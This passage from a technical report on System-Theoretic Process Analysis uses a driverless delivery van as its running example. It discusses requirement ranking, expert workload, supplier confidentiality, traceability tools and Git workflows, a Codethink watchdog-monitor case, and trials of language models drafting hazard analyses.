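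The impact factor accounts for the many flights a regulator's mistake can affect at once, but it also lowers the score of the controller closest to the danger. In one published example, a pilot who asks too late to land at a busy aerodrome in poor visibility scores 20 × 1 = 20, although everyone on board could die. A regulator who approves a flight some weeks late scores 4 × 6 = 24, although the worst result is the loss of part of a mission. The experts rated the pilot's error as much more urgent, which partly offsets the distortion. El Badaoui and colleagues acknowledge that one factor per controller may not represent the influence of each command. In a driverless van, the same rule would give the lowest weight to the software that brakes and steers.

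The team then ranked the requirements with a second formula:

score = 0.4 × type + 0.3 × novelty + 0.15 × time + 0.15 × cost

The type score is highest for a requirement that eliminates the cause and lowest for one that relies on training, signs or procedures. Novelty is 1 if existing regulations do not cover the requirement and 0 if they do. The time and cost scores are highest for requirements that are quick and cheap. The final priority also depends on the UCA that the requirement addresses.

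Because of the last two terms, a cheap fix can outrank a better one. In LS-7, a child crawls under the parked van to fetch a ball. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1 in equal steps, and the designers compare two requirements:

| Requirement | Type | Novelty | Time | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor beneath the van that blocks the motor | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A sign asking customers to keep children away | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

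The sign comes first on the list, although it protects the child much less than the sensor does. Both requirements address the same UCA, so the UCA's priority does not change their order. It makes sense to put the sign up while engineers develop the sensor, but a company that works down the list until its money runs out may end up with only the sign.

### What the simulation tests

The experts' scores are judgements, so the team tested the rankings with a Monte Carlo simulation. In each of 1,000 runs, the simulation randomly varied every score by up to 10% and recalculated the ranking. It then added the standard deviation of each item's rank to its average rank. A low total means a high priority.

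In the van example, the sign would score between 0.54 and 0.66, and the sensor between 0.45 and 0.55. The sign would therefore come first in nearly every run. That would show that the ranking is stable, but not that it is correct. The simulation would produce the same stable result if the weights were badly chosen or every expert had made the same mistake.

It is also a weak test of disagreement between experts. They choose from a few categories, and moving from 2 to 3 on a three-point scale changes a score by 50%, far more than the 10% in the simulation. A score of 0 never changes, because 10% of 0 is 0. If an expert wrongly believes that regulations already cover a requirement, the error remains in all 1,000 runs. Chen and colleagues also describe a check that sets one factor at a time to its lowest and highest plausible values, which is better suited to finding such problems. Experts do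 sometimes differ by more than 10%. Two in the study ranked a pair of UCAs in opposite orders. One UCA was about an aerodrome that does not tell aircraft to wait, and the other was about an operator that miscalculates an aircraft's load.

Adding the standard deviation also raises the total of any item whose rank varies a lot, which lowers its priority. A cautious team would probably want to look at uncertain dangers sooner.

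The highest-priority requirement in the published results is to confirm that documents have arrived. It addresses a late approval that nobody notices. The team classed it as a change that eliminates the cause, but asking for confirmation looks more like a procedure, the lowest class. Reclassifying it as a procedure would lower its score from 1 to 0.6 on the scale used for the van, a much larger change than any in the simulation.

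The team gave one of its lowest priorities to a limit on communication delays between air traffic control and an aircraft in a holding pattern with a nearly empty battery. They judged that regulations already cover this, which is a good reason to work on something else first. The scheme is useful for scheduling work, but its list is not a ranking of dangers. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the scheme is definitive or suits every system.

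### Waiting for experts

Ranking was also so time-consuming that the UK team wrote software to do the calculations. Joint meetings with experts from every organisation worked for the first two steps but were less effective for reviewing UCAs and scenarios, so the analysts sorted the results by organisation and met each one separately. Experts no longer had to sit through results that did not concern them, but some reviews reflected only one person's views.

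An STPA can take months even when it involves little work. *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a presentation, describes a small STPA of a programme that selects training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner worked on it for about an hour a week over roughly four months, or about 50 person-hours in total. The presenters call the result accurate but not exhaustive.

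Repeated refinement makes this kind of delay worse, because each round may need the same people again. If the van's brake engineer, an operator and a human factors specialist can meet once a fortnight, five rounds of questions will take about two months, even with one-hour meetings. More analysts would not help much, since the team is waiting for the specialists. Giving someone who knows enough the authority to answer simple questions between meetings would help more.

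### Too little detail, or too much

One of STPA's main attractions is that analysts can start before the designers have chosen the parts, but they have to return to the analysis when the details are known. Several requirements in the UK study leave out a number. For example, air traffic control must update modified flight plans within a period that is still "to be defined". The van's analysts also left T, the time allowed before pulling over, blank. The constraint can guide the design, but nobody can test it until the designers have chosen a value for T. If the designers then find that the computer cannot react within that time, the analysts will have to revisit the UCA.

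Starting with more detail does not solve the problem. Baumgart and colleagues tried both FMEA and STPA on Volvo's automated quarry and had trouble completing either one, because of the complexity and what they call "unfeasible work effort". They do not say how many hours they spent. Since FMEA ran into the same trouble, the size of the quarry probably contributed as much as the choice of method. They concluded that the right level of detail for STPA was hard to find, and that analysts looking for causes could easily get lost in the workings of a single machine.

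Their solution represents each machine as one box, which leaves out causes inside the machine. This is reasonable if each manufacturer has already analysed its own machine and the analysts can add a machine's internal detail back when a scenario depends on it.

Reusing earlier work may also help. *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues, 2023) applies STPA to two industrial robots, one that moves around by itself and one that works alongside people. It includes a list of losses and hazards for autonomous mobile systems, which a team with a similar robot could use as a starting point. But such a list saves work mainly in the first step, while most of the growth comes in the third and fourth.

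Pissoort and colleagues also stress the importance of the right vocabulary and point out that applying STPA to a new system differs from applying it to an existing one. Analysts may have to wait for design decisions on a new robot. They can look up the details of an existing one, but a new constraint may require changes to hardware that customers have already bought. A team that finds a missing sensor at that point may have to settle for a warning or a lower speed limit, each of which needs its own analysis.

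### Information that suppliers do not share

A carmaker buys many of its parts and software from other companies, which may not want to reveal how these products work. In *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023) interviewed 14 car safety experts with an average of 12 years' experience. Twelve said that carmakers and suppliers do not share full technical information. Twelve said that a subsystem's supplier does not receive the definition of the whole function it contributes to, such as automated driving. Eight said that suppliers usually lack the full list of driving situations.

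This causes trouble from the first step. A company that makes only the van's camera software cannot decide what counts as a hazard for the van. It also has to guess at the rest of the control structure, and a wrong guess may make the results wrong. If it asks the carmaker, it has to wait for an answer, and the carmaker may refuse.

Nouri and colleagues compare two diagrams for such a supplier: one of the whole system, with eight elements, and one of only the supplier's part, with two. They conclude that analysing the whole system would take about four times the effort. This figure comes from the ratio of elements rather than from measured hours. If effort depends more on the connections between elements, the difference could be much larger.

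In a proposed version called Sub-STPA, the carmaker analyses the whole vehicle and gives each supplier the safety requirements for its part. The supplier uses these requirements in place of losses and hazards, models only its own part, and then looks for UCAs and their causes as usual. It can pass requirements to its own suppliers in the same way.

Eleven of the 14 experts recommended Sub-STPA over ordinary STPA for a subsystem supplier. The interviewers had not told them which version was the researchers' own, so they were probably not just being polite. But they were judging an invented example, and nobody had yet shown that suppliers using Sub-STPA find the same problems as those using ordinary STPA, or finish sooner.

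Dividing the work also creates a risk that companies will miss hazards where their parts of the system meet. In LS-6, a filter in the van's contact sensor screens out potholes but delays the signal by 0.3 seconds. The sensor's supplier might consider this a good design because it prevents false alarms. Only someone who knows how soon the van can start to pull over would see the danger. The carmaker therefore has to include a maximum delay in the supplier's requirements, but it may not think to do so until it knows about the filter. Sub-STPA reduces how much companies need to share, but they still need a way to raise such questions.

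### When the software changes again

For an earlier study, *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*, Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022) spoke to eight people who work on automated driving. Companies would like to update driving software frequently, as they do with phone apps, and use data from the road to improve it. But before each update, they have to check how the change affects their existing safety work, including any FMEA, FTA or STPA. The results may lead to new requirements, which change the design again.

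The study's most specific figure is for hazard analysis and risk assessment, which the car industry uses to set its top-level safety goals. This analysis takes several weeks to months, and even a slight change to a function's speed range may require the company to revise it or start again. There is no equivalent figure for STPA, so we can't assume that an STPA takes the same time.

Because these checks take a lot of work, companies tend to collect several changes and assess them together. Suppose the van's software changes every week, and each review takes two weeks however many changes it covers. A team that reviewed the changes one at a time would fall further behind every week. If it reviews them in groups of four, it can keep up, but changes wait an average of a week and a half before their review starts. If one of the changes corrects a dangerous fault, the delay is a safety problem.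 The company also waits longer for road data that might show whether the change worked.

Nouri (2024) accepts in *Accelerating the Design Phase* that required safety work will always slow updates to some extent. For an STPA, the delay depends partly on whether the team can tell which results an update affects. If only the timing of the van's contact sensor changes, the analysts may need to revisit just LS-6 and a few other scenarios, but if they can't find those quickly, they may have to read every scenario. Identifying the affected scenarios would be difficult in the quarry, because Baumgart and colleagues found that there were rarely limits on how much an update could change a product's behaviour.

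### Does STPA take longer than the alternatives?

Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that Leveson and Thomas, in the Handbook, consider STPA more efficient in time and resources than older methods. The fertiliser plant study supports this view, since its STPA team was smaller and faster than the HAZOP team. In the Stuttgart experiment, however, the students took longer with STPA.

Some of the disagreement may come from what people measure. Suppose an STPA takes 200 hours and finds 100 useful scenarios, while an FMEA takes 120 hours and finds 40. The STPA takes more time overall but only two hours per useful scenario, compared with three for the FMEA. A manager with a fixed deadline will care about the total, while a researcher comparing methods may care more about the time per scenario. Totals also vary because a team that stops counting after one round will report far fewer hours than one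 that keeps counting as it repeats the analysis after every design change.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss report an encouraging total effort at Google, which analysed some of its most complex systems with "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" and found hundreds of scenarios. Engineers could address these through quick fixes and planned changes before they caused outages.

Small diagrams partly explain why STPA takes little effort at Google. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, writes that a typical control structure there has 10 to 15 boxes. One analysis used only four, and the team immediately noticed that one controller lacked feedback it needed for its decisions. Google has also adapted STPA to be more practical for commercial software, according to its podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, so the effort there may differ from that of the full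 method.

The figure also excludes the time it takes to learn STPA. Google began its training in 2021 with a class of 40 people, and Holthaus says that new analysts need guidance from someone with experience. A two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw useful control structures, mainly because they struggled to choose the right level of detail. About half of the people who registered for a later three-day workshop did not attend, and most of those who attended had not gone on to analyse their own systems. A company without experienced analysts can therefore expect its first STPA to take longer than Google's do now.

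Google's experience also doesn't show how long an STPA of a robot or a vehicle would take, because the company analysed software systems and neither account covers a machine that moves among people. The van's analysts have to consider icy roads, stopping distances, dirty sensors and people who behave unexpectedly. Google's engineers can ask colleagues about the company's own software, while a carmaker may depend on a supplier that will not answer. Correcting a problem in the van may require a new sensor underneath it, whereas Google can correct many problems by changing a program. Someone would have to design and test that sensor and install it in every van, and the analysts would have to do another round of analysis to find out how it could go wrong.

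## Traceability, tools and version control

When analysts change an STPA, they have to find the earlier results that the change affects. They could reread the few dozen entries in the van's analysis, but not an analysis with 300 unsafe control actions (UCAs). Traceability means recording links from each result back to the hazards and losses that justify it. These links should narrow the search.

### The analysis as a graph

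In mathematics, a graph is a set of items joined by links. The items in an STPA are its losses, hazards, constraints, responsibilities, UCAs and scenarios, and each link runs from an item to the one that justifies it. One chain in the van's analysis looks like this:

C-17 → LS-3 → UCA-4 → H-1 → L-1

After a "hold" order, the van must stay where it is (C-17), because the computer might otherwise respond to the order by pulling over (LS-3). Pulling over is unsafe while a person is beneath the van (UCA-4), since the van would violate its minimum distance (H-1) and could kill someone (L-1).

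Read from left to right, the chain explains why C-17 exists, which is useful to an engineer who wants to remove it to simplify the software. Read from right to left, it shows what depends on each item. If item x changes, the entries to check are

{y : a chain of links leads from y to x}

Rewording LS-3 affects only C-17 and its test, whereas redefining H-1 affects six of the 13 UCAs for "pull over" alone, along with their scenarios and constraints.

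The analysts have to search in only one direction. If they went up from C-17 to L-1 and then back down, they would reach almost the whole analysis, because all three of the van's hazards link to L-1.

### Adding a "resume trip" command

Suppose a van pulls over because mud has covered its front camera, and a passer-by wipes the camera clean. The company adds a "resume trip" command so that the remote operator can tell the van to rejoin traffic and continue its route. The existing "release" command only lifts the ban on moving that follows a contact or a "hold" order.

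The analysts start by going through the four types of UCA for the new command.

| Type | Does it lead to a hazard if the operator... | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | does not give the command when the van is fit to drive and is standing where traffic may be unable to avoid it? | H-2 |
| Provided | gives it while the van's sensors are still unreliable? | H-1 |
| Provided | gives it while someone is standing in front of the van to clean the camera? | H-1 |
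| Too early | gives it while the van is still pulling over and part of it is in a lane? | H-2 |
| Too late | gives it only after the van has blocked a lane for several minutes? | H-2 |
| Wrong order | gives it before "release", while a person is beneath the van? | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable, because the command is a single message | None |

Eclipse's *RAFIA STPA Procedure*, a guide to using STPA on software, requires analysts to record a reason whenever they mark a type as not applicable. If the designers replaced the message with a button that the operator has to hold down, the reason in the last row would no longer be true, and anyone who read it would know to analyse that row.

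Next, the analysts look for old entries that the command affects. Nothing depends on the new command yet, so they have to identify the first affected items without the links. They find two: the computer's record that a stop order is in force, which "resume trip" could cancel, and the "move off" command, which the computer now has a new reason to issue. The links from these two items lead to six of the nine constraints that came from the loss scenarios.

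| Constraint | Question to reopen | Test to add |
|---|---|---|
| C-15: After a restart, treat the space beneath as possibly occupied | Does "resume trip" override this caution? | Cut the power after a contact, then send the command |
| C-16: Keep a contact record until someone has looked and released the van | Can the command move a van that nobody has released? | Leave a dummy beneath the van and send the command |
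| C-17: Stay in place after "hold" | What happens if "hold" and "resume trip" arrive almost together? | Send both, in either order, in every operating mode |
| C-20: Stay still for at least 1 second after an emergency stop | Can the command shorten the wait? | Send it within that second |
| C-21: Check beneath the van before leaving a standstill | Does the computer still check when a person has told it to go? | Put a child-sized dummy beneath the van and send the command |
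| C-22: Reject movement commands more than 0.1 seconds old | Does the limit cover the operator's messages? | Delay the command by a minute |

In answering the question about C-22, the analysts find that its time limit applies only to commands that reach the motor and steering. If the phone network delays "resume trip" by a minute, the driving computer will respond to the old message with a new command to the motor, which C-22 allows. By then a child may be standing in front of the van. The analysts therefore add C-24, which requires the computer to reject a "resume trip" message more than 2 seconds old.

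The other three constraints can stay as they are because none of them depends on who tells the van to move. C-18 and C-19 concern how the computer treats the contact sensor, and C-23 concerns brakes that leak on a hill.

C-12 shows why the analysts need the UCA table as well as the links. It requires the van to keep pulling over until it is completely out of the lane. It is linked to "pull over", so the search from "move off" does not find it. The "too early" row leads the analysts to C-12 because it describes a van that receives "resume trip" halfway through the manoeuvre.

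### What the links miss

A search can only follow links that somebody has recorded. For example, a van at 30 km/h is estimated to travel 25 metres before a stop order leaves the office, which allows the operator two seconds to react. This estimate assumes that the operator is not busy with something else, but nobody recorded that assumption, so a search would miss it.

"Resume trip" makes that assumption doubtful. Before sending the command, the operator has to study the video, check the sensors and perhaps talk to the person who cleaned the camera. If another van starts behaving strangely and the operator needs 20 seconds to finish, that van will have travelled about 190 metres before the operator sends the stop order. The search described above would miss this because no link connects "resume trip" on one van with a late stop order on another.

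Recording the assumption as a separate item partly solves this problem. Eclipse's procedure tells analysts to document their design assumptions, especially about safety-critical parts of the system. The van's analysts could add "A-1: the operator can react to any van within two seconds" and link it to the remote operator. Anyone who gave the operator a new task would then see A-1 and could check whether it still held. This does not help with assumptions the analysts do not realise they are making.

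Links also help little when most of the system changes. If the company replaced its operators with a program that supervised a thousand vans, a search through the links would return much of the analysis. According to Eclipse's procedure, starting again may be more effective than reworking an analysis if the team's understanding of the scope or control structure has changed radically.

### Spreadsheets and specialised tools

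Analysts can store the graph in almost anything. MIT's *STAMP Tools*, a list of software that the university has not assessed, notes that some people work effectively with pencil and paper, whiteboards or simple spreadsheets. Spreadsheets become a problem as the analysis grows, because a link is often just a label, such as "H-1", typed into a cell. If a colleague renumbers the hazards, the label stays the same and refers to the wrong hazard.

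King (2024) looked for a better STPA tool for the nuclear industry in *Assessing the Suitability of Software Tools for the System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, a master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland. King drew up 32 requirements from published research and two focus groups with seven participants in total. One requirement fits the "resume trip" problem almost exactly: when an analyst adds a control action, the tool should highlight the constraints to review and the need for new UCAs and scenarios.

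The practitioners cared most about links and an easily editable control structure diagram. They considered risk priority numbers too time-consuming and suggested using the links to set priorities instead, for example by starting with UCAs that lead to the most severe loss.

King then tried to enter an existing analysis of a reactor's water supply into six tools, and scored five of them. King spent about 30 hours trying to set up the sixth, CAIRIS, on two computers without success. King also tried its online demo but could not create a control structure in it.

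| Tool | Requirements met | Partly met | Not met | Highlights what to review after a change to the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPro SA | 14 | 11 | 7 | Partly |
| RMStudio | 13 | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| astah System Safety | 12 | 8 | 12 | No |
| STPA Viewpoint for Capella | 11 | 12 | 9 | Partly |
| XSTAMPP | 7 | 10 | 15 | No |

XSTAMPP is a free tool from the University of Stuttgart. When King tested it, it had not been updated for about five years, its official instructions had disappeared, and some of its filters did not work properly. It can also check a model of the software against formal logic, but King did not test this feature.

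Capella is a program for modelling the design of a whole system, and its STPA add-on keeps the analysis in the same model. The add-on was the only one of the five tools to fully meet the requirement to trace design decisions back to STPA results. For the van, for example, an engineer could start from the sensor underneath it and find LS-7, the scenario about the child and the ball. But King could not get the add-on to list the UCAs for a particular hazard. It also replaced King's identifiers with its own whenever King added a result. This is a serious flaw for traceability, because a test report that cites "UCA-2.1" becomes hard to use once that UCA has a different identifier.

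VisualPro SA was the only tool King recommended assessing further. Its diagram of the links showed that some UCAs in the reactor analysis were not linked to any hazard, an error nobody had corrected in the original. However, the tool allows only one control structure per analysis. It also cannot link a scenario to more than one UCA, so analysts have to copy a shared scenario for each UCA and keep the copies up to date.

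None of the five tools warned about badly formed results, such as a UCA without a context. None fully met the requirement to highlight results that need review after a change to the design itself, which is the more common kind of change once engineers are building the system.

The scores are a rough guide because King did all the scoring alone, gave every requirement the same weight and copied in a finished analysis instead of doing a new one. The Capella add-on might do better in a project that already uses Capella. The thesis does not test whether any of the tools helps analysts find more hazards or finish sooner. Some of the tools have probably changed since 2024, although *FASR*, a 2026 paper about a program that finds UCAs from a model of the system, still reports relatively little automation for STPA.

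### Analyses written as text or code

Another approach is to write the analysis as plain text in a fixed format, so that a program can read it. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2022), in *Tool Support for System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, describe PASTA, a free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code that works this way. One of the van's hazards would look like this:

```
H2 "The van stops where other traffic may be unable to avoid it" [L1, L2]
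```

The brackets hold the links to the losses. PASTA displays a warning if no other item refers to an entry that should be referenced, or if a control action has no UCA. If the van's analysts added "resume trip" to the control structure and forgot to analyse it, they would see the second warning. But it would disappear once they wrote one UCA, even though the command has at least six.

PASTA draws the control structure and a map of the links from the text, so analysts don't have to rearrange boxes by hand after a change. The map can become too crowded to read, but it can be filtered. In one example with about 100 UCAs, filtering by a single control action leaves two. PASTA can also display Thomas's context tables. It updates a table as soon as the analyst completes a rule (Kreiß, 2022, *Context Tables in the System-Theoretic Process Analysis Domain Specific Language*).

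The tool has since gained features beyond record-keeping. According to ecosyste.ms' *PASTA*, a copy of the project's own description, the tool can generate fault trees from an STPA and translate UCAs into logical formulas. It then uses the formulas to generate a model of how the software should behave. An error in a UCA can therefore carry over into the software's design.

Petzold and von Hanxleden also planned a feature for changes like "resume trip". When the analyst edited an item, PASTA would highlight everything the edit affected. Kiel University, where PASTA was developed, has offered the feature as a topic for a bachelor's thesis, but MIT's list of PASTA's features does not include it.

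Raeisdanaei and colleagues go a step further and write the analysis in the programming language Python. Each loss, hazard, UCA and scenario is an object, meaning a bundle of data with named parts. A hazard has three main parts: the system, the unsafe condition and the list of losses. In simplified form, H-2 would be:

```python
H2 = Hazard("H-2", "The van",
            "stops where other traffic may be unable to avoid it",
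            [L1, L2])
```

L1 and L2 here are the loss objects themselves. If someone deletes the definition of L2, Python reports an error the next time it runs the file, whereas a spreadsheet would keep the label "L-2" in its cell. A UCA object holds the usual five parts, including the links to hazards, so a few lines of code could list every UCA that leads to H-2. The engineers draw the control structure in draw.io, and the framework converts the boxes and arrows into objects.

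The links can extend into the system's software. In one of Raeisdanaei and colleagues' examples, each software component has a list of its STPA responsibilities, and the program stops with an error if the list is empty. The van's braking component might list R-1 (slow down when something is in the way) and R-4 (stop when the operator orders it). An engineer who edited that component to support "resume trip" would see R-4 and know which part of the analysis to reread.

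This check only confirms that the label exists, so a component labelled R-1 could still brake too late. The paper's experiments concern using a language model to draft results, so they do not show how much time the linked objects save.

### What version control adds

Text and code also work well with Git, the program that most software teams use to record each version of their files, who changed it and why. Paul Albertella of the software company Codethink describes keeping STPA results in Git next to the source code, in a structured text format called YAML. When someone proposes a change, the team can have a program do the following:

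- reject the change if it breaks a rule, for example if a UCA does not refer to a hazard
- look for gaps, such as a UCA without a constraint
- start an impact analysis if the change adds or alters a control action
- report which constraints have tests
- make these results a condition for releasing the software

For the van, a single proposed change could contain the code for "resume trip", its UCAs, C-24 and the new tests. Reviewers would see every added or altered line and could ask why the change did not mention C-12. After approval, the company could tag the set as version 5.0. If a van running that version later hit someone, investigators could retrieve the analysis as it stood at release, without entries added after the accident.

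Some specialised tools can also compare versions; Astah's feature list, for example, includes merging files and comparing diagrams. The main advantage of keeping the analysis as text in Git is that engineers review it in the same place and at the same time as the code it describes.

After discussions with Leveson and others in 2018, Codethink worked with Thomas to apply STPA to a software platform for autonomous vehicles. The company put the analysis in a public Git repository, AV-STPA, where outsiders can read it and see how it developed. Most companies keep such records confidential, and Codethink believed this was the first public project of its kind. It expected most of the analysis to apply to other autonomous vehicles, because STPA starts from general problems and adds the details of a particular design later.

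The company called the repository "incomplete and not perfect". The repository is probably most useful as a worked example, because a team with a different vehicle would still have to check every assumption against its own design.

An analysis kept in Git can pass the automatic checks and still be wrong. It may contain a UCA with an unrealistic context, a link to the wrong hazard or a constraint that does not prevent anything. Eclipse's procedure therefore ends with two independent reviews. An STPA practitioner checks that the team followed the method and recorded its results coherently, and an expert on the system checks that the technical information and conclusions make sense.

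*TSF process feedback, part 4*, by Codethink engineer Thursfield, shows the work this kind of review involves. It describes the assurance case for the company's Linux-based operating system, CTRL OS. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a product meets its goals. The team keeps the CTRL OS case in Git and releases an up-to-date version with the product every month. If an engineer changes a file used as evidence for a statement, a program flags the statement as "suspect", and the expert who originally assessed it has to confirm that it is still true.

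Thursfield reports that the experts catch problems early in their reviews, so the team rarely has to undo a change. But the reviews slow development. Removing a blank space from one line can require four reviewers, and sometimes the right expert is away. The team can accept a change before the review, but the affected statements then get a score of zero until someone has checked them. Thursfield advises keeping the graph small, because every extra link can trigger another review.

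The team also found that keeping diagrams in Git does not ensure that engineers update them, since changes to images are hard to review or search. An STPA relies on its control structure diagram, which is a good reason to generate the diagram from text, as PASTA does. Some evidence also comes from outside the repository and can change at any time, so the same version of the files may produce different warnings on different days. The team therefore runs the check on the files with and without the proposed change, and shows only the warnings that the change adds.

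### Codethink's Safety Monitor

A case from CTRL OS shows how test results can correct an analysis as well as the software. The account comes from Codethink, which sells the product and promotes the process it used.

The system has three main parts. Critical processes, the programs that do the safety-related work, regularly report their condition to the Safety Monitor, another of Codethink's open-source programs. If all the reports arrive with values within set limits, and the Monitor finds no fault in itself, it signals a device called a watchdog every 100 milliseconds. If the signal stops, the watchdog puts the system into a safe state, for example by restarting it.

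Codethink wanted the watchdog to act whenever the system was unsafe, and only then. One constraint from an initial STPA required the Monitor to stop signalling the watchdog if any reports did not arrive on schedule.

The engineers turned this constraint into a test on real hardware. They set up a mock critical process, made it stop reporting, and used the Monitor's logs to see whether the signal to the watchdog stopped and how long that took. They ran the test on every proposed change to CTRL OS and repeatedly on the main version, which gave them around 500 results a week.

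According to the Monitor's documentation and settings, the signal should have stopped after 135 seconds. The average was 117 seconds. Together with the Monitor's developers, the engineers traced the difference to the way the test worked:

1. To make the mock process stop reporting, the test restarted it with different settings.
2. The Monitor kept recent reports in a buffer, a temporary store, and did not empty it when a process restarted.
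3. It counted the 135 seconds from the last report in the buffer instead of from the restart.
4. The contents of the buffer varied from one test to the next, so the measured time varied too.

The Monitor's developers changed it to clear the buffer when a process restarts, and documented the expected behaviour. Further tests showed consistent times.

Stopping 18 seconds early can also cause a hazard, because a watchdog that acts too soon might restart the van's driving computer while the van is crossing a railway line. Repeating the test was important because a single run might have come close to 135 seconds and looked normal.

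While reading the logs to explain the short times, the engineers noticed messages about a "pause indicator". They found in the Monitor's documentation and source code that any process could pause the Monitor's check for reports from another process, and that by default this was possible for every process it monitored. A faulty program could therefore pause the checks on a critical process, which could then stop reporting without triggering the watchdog.

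The original STPA did not include the "pause" command. The engineers added it as a control action, examined how it could be unsafe and derived new constraints. They also asked the Monitor's developers to disable pausing by default.

No check on the links could have found this omission. PASTA can warn about a control action without a UCA, but only if the control action is in the file. The analysis could have passed every automatic check without mentioning "pause", a command that disabled the safeguard. Engineers found the omission because they read the logs closely after seeing an unexpected number.

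They might also have found it sooner and with less work. The Monitor's documentation already described pausing, so comparing its list of commands with the control structure would have revealed the gap before any test ran. The van's analysts could likewise compare their control structure with every message the driving computer accepts.

The case is a good argument for testing constraints repeatedly and reopening the analysis when results are surprising. It is weaker evidence for STPA itself, because any team that tested the documented timeout could have noticed the 117 seconds. Codethink does not report how many hours the work took or how many other tests found nothing. Its engineers could read the Monitor's source code and talk to the people who wrote it. A carmaker that buys a similar monitor from a supplier might see the same odd result and be unable to find out why.

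## Using language models to draft the analysis

The tools in the previous section store and check results that people write. Since 2023, researchers have also tried having language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write the results. Two recent tools divide the work between people and models differently: the Python framework that Raeisdanaei and colleagues developed, and Meta-STPA, which *Who Analyses the Analyser?* introduced in July 2026.

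| Part of the analysis | Python framework (2025) | Meta-STPA (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Engineers write them | The model drafts them |
| Control structure | Engineers draw it | The model drafts it from a short description and a list of possible control actions |
| UCAs | The model drafts a requested number | The model fills slots that an ordinary program creates |
| Loss scenarios | The model drafts a requested number | Not included |
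| Constraints on controllers | Not tested | The model drafts one for each UCA |
| Review | An engineer removes wrong results and adds missing ones | Automatic checks, with an optional review by an engineer after each step |

### Early trials with ChatGPT

The first trials had mixed results. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's analyses of a car's automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand with published human analyses. When ChatGPT was given only the names of the system and the method, it missed UCAs that the human analysts had found. When experts discussed each step with it, the resulting list included all the human analysts' UCAs and added others, but this approach took the most time and skill. The human analysis of the brake was easy to improve on, since it listed only four UCAs for the brake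 command and gave hardly any context for them.

Qi and colleagues also found a trade-off in prompt wording. A prompt built around the five parts of a UCA raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points compared with a plain question, but it produced 1.5 fewer correct UCAs per control action than a prompt with general instructions.

Other trials were less encouraging. According to *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a workshop presentation, ChatGPT did not produce a single hazard that met the Handbook's definition. When the user asked it to try again with a satellite as the system, it gave a malfunction of the onboard processor, which is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two trials from 2023 and 2024 in which at most about half of the results were correct. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell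 and colleagues (2025) still found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini carried out an STPA on their own.

### What reviewers accepted in 2025

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave their model more information than earlier teams gave theirs. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a picture of the control structure for an aircraft's wheel brakes, lists of losses and hazards, and some example results. The model drafted 50 UCAs from one prompt and 50 loss scenarios from another. People familiar with STPA then judged each one.

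| Result | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCAs | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The figure for scenarios is inflated because the list of hazards included some from the Handbook's other examples, such as a satellite that cannot collect scientific data. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 dealt with these unrelated hazards, yet the reviewers accepted all 22 as correct and useful in an analysis of aircraft brakes. Only 27 of the 50 were both accepted and about the right hazards.

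Some of the published scenarios also resemble the isolated factors that Leveson and Thomas warn against. One attributes the loss of an aircraft's structural integrity to a wing failure. This scenario has nothing to do with the brakes and does not explain why the wing failed.

The experiment measured how many drafts were acceptable, which is little help in estimating how many dangers the model missed. A model could score 100% with 50 correct UCAs about braking too late and none about braking during take-off.

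The team also tested whether the model could link hazards to losses, using 75 pairs from five of the Handbook's examples. The model got about 66 pairs right, with accuracy ranging from 75% to 100% across the examples. All of its errors were links that the Handbook did not contain, and some of those may be correct. For instance, the Handbook does not link the unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation with physical injury to a non-patient, although the connection seems clear. Extra links are also less harmful than missing ones, because they give analysts more to read after a change, while a missing link can hide a result that the change affects.

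The Handbook is public, so the model may have seen the test cases in training, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge. This especially matters for the linking test, because the Handbook contains the answers. A better test would use a company's unpublished analysis.

### One slot for every command and type

A model that has to write 50 UCAs can choose which commands to cover. Meta-STPA removes that choice:

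1. The model drafts the losses, hazards and control structure from the engineer's description.
2. An ordinary program goes through every controller and control action and creates four slots for each action, one per type of UCA.
3. The model fills each slot with a UCA or explains why that type does not apply.
4. The program creates a constraint slot for each UCA, and the model fills those too.

For the van's seven commands, the program would create 28 slots, one per UCA type for each command, so the model could not skip the case where "pull over" comes too late. But some commands need more than one slot per type. "Pull over" has 13 UCAs, including five of the second type, and the program would have room for only four.

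The team ran the tool on an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, using one model from each of five companies. All five models completed every analysis, but the average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 to 183 across the models. Since the program creates four slots per control action, dividing a model's average by four gives the approximate number of control actions in its control structure.

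| Model | UCAs per system | Control actions implied | Constraints per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 11 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91 | 23 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101 | 25 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 183 | 46 | 177 |

There are fewer constraints than UCAs, so the UCA counts appear to include slots that a model left empty but explained. The spread in counts therefore comes mainly from the control structures. Claude Sonnet 4 included about four times as many control actions as GPT-4o, and the program multiplied the difference.

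The longer analyses may cover commands that the shorter ones miss, or may just split the same commands more finely. These results don't show which, because no safety engineers analysed the same systems for comparison. All five models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models may draw better control structures, but filling every slot would not be evidence of that.

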